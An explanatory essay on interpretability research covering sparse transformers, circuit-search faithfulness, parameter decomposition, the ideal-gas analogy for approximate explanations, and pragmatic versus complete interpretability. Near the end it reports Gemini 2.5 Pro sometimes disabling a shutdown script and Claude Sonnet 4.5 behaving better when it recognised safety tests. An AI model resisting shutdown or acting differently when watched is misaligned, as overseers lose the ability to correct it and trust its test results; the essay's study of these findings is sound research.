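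The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out five of the neurons. One approximately holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and others hold the maximum of all but one of the numbers. These are useful because when the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. A handmade network that extends this idea reaches 99%, but it has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match them to most of the trained ones. The other 11 trained neurons have denser connections, and the small errors in the approximations add up.

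The modular-addition transformer has more than 200,000 parameters, so size alone does not explain the failure. Most of its neurons fall into five groups that each repeat a single pattern, so a few formulas cover hundreds of neurons. ARC also sets a stricter standard, counting the discovery of what a neuron represents as a success only once someone can derive the network's accuracy from it. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if such a derivation estimated the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling.

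### Training a language model to be readable

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to describe, much as Rudin advises. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

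They then looked for circuits behind 20 simple behaviours, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each behaviour, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other nodes that could still perform the task to a chosen standard with all other nodes fixed at their average activations. At the same standard, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary (dense) model that predicts text equally well. Removing the circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance.

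The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second. These parts have only 41 connections in the whole network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think that someone could have understood them without knowing the task.

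Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough. This description lets one predict the circuit's mistakes. A nested list with two opening brackets among 40 tokens averages 2/40 = 0.05, less than the 1/10 = 0.1 of a flat list with one opening bracket among ten tokens. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and unmatched brackets in a comment made it close a flat list with too many. Dense models of similar ability also made the first mistake.

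This is better evidence than a good score on the original prompts, because the explanation predicted unexpected errors in the unpruned model. But Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description omits other components that have another 1,217 connections.

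These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For a fixed total size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. In the more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

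### Readable circuits that the model does not use

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's Fellows Program repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had reported, and the circuits looked interpretable. The researcher nevertheless concluded that the search can produce circuits that misrepresent the model, on four grounds:

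- **A meaningless task.** The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that continued sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes.
- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attends strongly to the name when it chooses a pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the search kept only nodes that are nearly silent on everything except names.
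- **Changed roles.** One node distinguishes questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model. Another responds to female names in the circuit and to male names in the original.
- **Different answers on new prompts.** The search used sentences with one male and one female name, where the pronoun should match the first. A circuit can pass by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

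The last result came from 100 searches on one model, 77 of which met the target on the original prompts. The searches differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, yet they led to circuits with opposite behaviour on the new prompts. Earlier studies had found that switching off parts of a network with random weights can make it perform well on image tasks, so a search that chooses what to remove can create a mechanism that wasn't already there.

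The replication differed from the original method in an important way: it set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training itself. It also does not invalidate the bracket result, because Gao and colleagues tested that prediction on the unpruned model. They had written that their ablation test was imperfect and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

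### From small networks to existing language models

The arithmetic networks are easier to describe completely than a large language model because researchers know the function that the network should compute, the network does nothing else, and they can run every input. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and no formula gives the right continuation of most of them. Nanda and colleagues add that large models use more and larger circuits, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

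Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate between its activations and the dense model's at every layer, so that a computation could pass from one model to the other and still give the dense model's predictions. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" node and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a node that predicts colons had a weaker effect.

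The bridge experiments are preliminary and involved dense models with only four layers. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to explain an entire frontier model. They suggest instead training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception. They acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

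Parameter decomposition works on the dense model's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in 2025. The method writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, for example

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each uᵢ and vᵢ is a vector. On an input x, component i contributes uᵢ(vᵢ · x), so a component whose vᵢ is at right angles to x contributes nothing and can be removed without changing the output. The aim is to find components that add up to the original weights, but of which only a few matter on any one input. If this succeeds, each component is a part of the network itself, and there is no substitute model whose errors need correcting.

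*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats sparse models as a place to develop methods that could later apply to such components. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Its test models include the one Gao and colleagues trained on code.

By 2026, the developers of parameter decomposition were applying it to language models, and they ran into the same problem as the replication when they pruned the resulting graphs. Suppose four components contribute 5, −3, −2 and 1 to an output. Removing the first three leaves the output unchanged at 1, so a search for a small circuit could discard them all, even though removing only the first would change the output to −4. To address this, the developers train their decompositions by removing random selections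 of the supposedly unimportant components, and more recently by letting an adversary choose the selection that does the most damage. An unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so they make it choose one selection for a whole batch of inputs.

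## Whether an approximation can still explain

Outside a few small networks, nearly all the explanations described so far are approximate. Rudin concludes that such explanations must be wrong, but scientists explain much of nature with theories they know to be inaccurate. Philosophers call this idealisation, which means deliberately describing something as simpler than it is.

### The ideal gas law and its limits

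The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas:

PV = nRT

R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another, which is true of no real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects both errors:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a measures the attraction between the molecules of a particular gas, and b measures the space they take up. The table gives the pressure of one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin (27 °C).

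| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Error of the ideal gas law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 0.25 litres | 99.8 bar | 62.1 bar | 61% |

The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, but it is accurate enough to estimate the ideal gas law's error. For one mole of carbon dioxide at this temperature, that error is about 10/V per cent, with V in litres, as long as it is small. A physicist who can tolerate an error of 1 per cent can therefore use the ideal gas law for volumes above about 10 litres, and can work this out without a new measurement.

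Someone looking at a saliency map usually can't make this calculation, because the map gives the slope at one image but not how fast the slope changes. Users of LIME rarely see its error on fresh inputs. Unlike the physicist, they usually can't tell when to stop using the approximation.

### Explanations as models of a model

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare methods such as LIME to scientific modelling. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. They expect to hear a few relevant causes and to ask further questions. A local model of a network instead gives them a tool for answering "what if" questions themselves. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics in this way, although it breaks down at very large and very small scales.

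To use an approximation safely, a person must know which of its properties match the network's, which do not, and which nobody has checked. Mittelstadt and colleagues take this division from Hesse's work on scientific models. They found that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or describing where the approximations hold. An expert may know the limits already, but a rejected loan applicant who receives the same approximation probably won't.

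*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also makes the value of an approximate explanation depend on knowing where it departs from the model. It adds that the interpretable models Rudin recommends are themselves simplifications of the world. But Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. A short scoring formula used by a court may be wrong about crime, but a defendant can read exactly how it produced the score. If the court instead uses a black box with an approximate explanation, the defendant can't be sure how the score was produced.

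In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin use the philosopher Will Fleisher's term "model-of-model" for a post-hoc explanation, because it models a network that itself models something in the world. Defenders of post-hoc methods have used this idea to answer Rudin. They grant that LIME computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives a different output. But the ideal gas law also differs from a real gas in its workings and results, and learning it still helps people understand gases. They argue that neither kind of difference therefore rules out understanding.

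An idealisation may even leave out things that matter. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain how vampire bats' habit of feeding hungry neighbours could evolve. These false assumptions remove complications, making it easier to see that returning favours is beneficial in the long run. LIME similarly greys out the parts of an image that it rates as unimportant. In one well-known case, this revealed that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

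The analogy is weaker when LIME gives a feature no weight at all. A physicist has good reason to ignore the attraction term an²/V² at 25 litres, where it is only 0.006 bar, but not at 0.25 litres, where it is 58 bar. In the earlier two-neuron example, LIME gave x no weight at x = 2, although a small increase in x would have lowered the output. The defenders concede that LIME and SHAP often disagree and that many current uses may lack support. They conclude only that an approximate explanation can in principle give real understanding.

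### Inexact descriptions of real parts

The linear formula that LIME produces need not exist anywhere in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard for mechanistic explanations. These must be "ontic" (referring to things really in the network), trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and make predictions that an experiment could refute. On this view, a network that has learned to generalise already contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour in the structures it learned. An account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at every layer.

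An inexact explanation can therefore be more faithful to how a network works than one that matches every output. The formulas for the 433 neurons in the modular-addition network are inexact, but they describe neurons that exist. The cross-layer transcoder's account of the XOR network is closer to a mere story, because it describes one step where the network takes two, even though the transcoder reproduced every output in its data.

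Ayonrinde and Jaburi still leave room for approximation. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but a safety guarantee may need a much more precise one. The most precise account possible would include a lot of noise.

They also note that the field depends on the assumption that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, but they give no argument for it. If networks rely heavily on concepts that people cannot grasp, the ideal explanation might exist and people might still have only approximations to it.

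In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose ways to choose between competing explanations. One is to ask whether an explanation is hard to vary. They give an explanation E the score

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the observed data and k(E) is the complexity of E. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score. If someone can keep patching an explanation after each failure without making it worse by this measure, its fit to the data is weak evidence for it. A further test is how well the explanation predicts observations that nobody had when they wrote it.

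### True of the network, false of the world

Scientists often explain a network because they want to learn about the thing it predicts, such as a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a network's opacity need not prevent this. Sullivan sees the main obstacle as link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. As Jensen (2026) describes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, until scientists reduce this uncertainty, the model shows only how the phenomenon could come about. Critics reply that explaining why a phenomenon occurs also requires understanding the network.

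Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate network would not be enough to explain the phenomenon it predicts, because the network may work differently from the phenomenon. They begin with networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right on an X-ray. The maps were correct, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers predicted the diagnosis though they had nothing to do with the disease. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

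Testing at more hospitals exposes such an error only if the misleading feature fails to predict the disease at one of them. Suppose that, at every hospital, sick patients lie in one position and healthy patients in another. A network that detects the position and one that detects the disease will make the same predictions everywhere, so their accuracy cannot distinguish them. To tell the networks apart, someone would have to find or create an image of a sick patient lying in the position of the healthy ones, and would already need to know that the position is not part of the disease.

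One could design the network to follow the known causes of the disease, but then the knowledge would come from the designer, not the explanation. A faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but scientists need other evidence to confirm it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about mechanisms found inside networks. The X-ray maps were still valuable for finding out what was wrong with the classifier.

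### Judging explanations by their use

Some purposes may not require an explanation. One philosophical argument holds that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so the concept does little to help with the problems that made people ask for it. For example, someone worried about unfair decisions could test the decisions for unfairness directly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a related position in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses an AI safety goal, finds a measurable task on current models that can stand in for it, and uses the simplest method that works. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that its instructions conflicted. When they changed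 the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

The team's work on sparse autoencoders had contributed to this change. During 2024, the researchers found designs with lower approximation error, but they could not say what people could do with an error that was smaller but still not zero. They learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that detectors built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false.

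The team's main example of a success comes from Anthropic. In safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that this simple method was more effective than complex ones. The method did not require a full account of how the model recognises a test. Nanda later defended the J-lens on similar grounds, as a crude but useful tool.

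Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a similar standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They consider a finding valuable if it helps people make decisions outside interpretability research. But success on a chosen task can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

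### Situations that nobody has tested

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the search for complete explanations in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares using a safety method that works for unknown reasons to repairing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. The repair may fail later, and nobody will know when to expect the failure. Gao also thinks that future AI systems will look very different from current ones, so methods that work on today's models may stop working.

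If someone had tested the gas law on carbon dioxide only at volumes between 10 and 25 litres, they would never have seen an error of more than about 1%, and they could not have predicted the 61% error at 0.25 litres from those results alone. Someone who knew that the law ignores the attraction between molecules would have expected larger errors when the molecules were close together. Similarly, a low average error on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how accurate an explanation will be on a rare or new kind of prompt, but knowing the mechanism may help to predict where the explanation will fail.

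The DeepMind team is less worried about this because it expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. It also supports some work on the more ambitious goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when interpretability methods must compete on a task with methods that ignore a network's internals, researchers will keep whatever scores best, even if it doesn't help them understand anything.

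Complete explanations are not yet available as an alternative. Gao admits that all existing methods score zero on the strictest tests the field can devise, and that full understanding may be impossible. One commenter on Gao's post argued that answering even one question about a network with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Backup components like those in GPT-2 make this hard in practice.

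Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether small regions, each with its own valid explanation, might cover all the relevant inputs even if no single explanation holds everywhere. Such a collection of explanations could be useful if people knew each region's boundaries. They would have to test the network again for any input outside all the regions.
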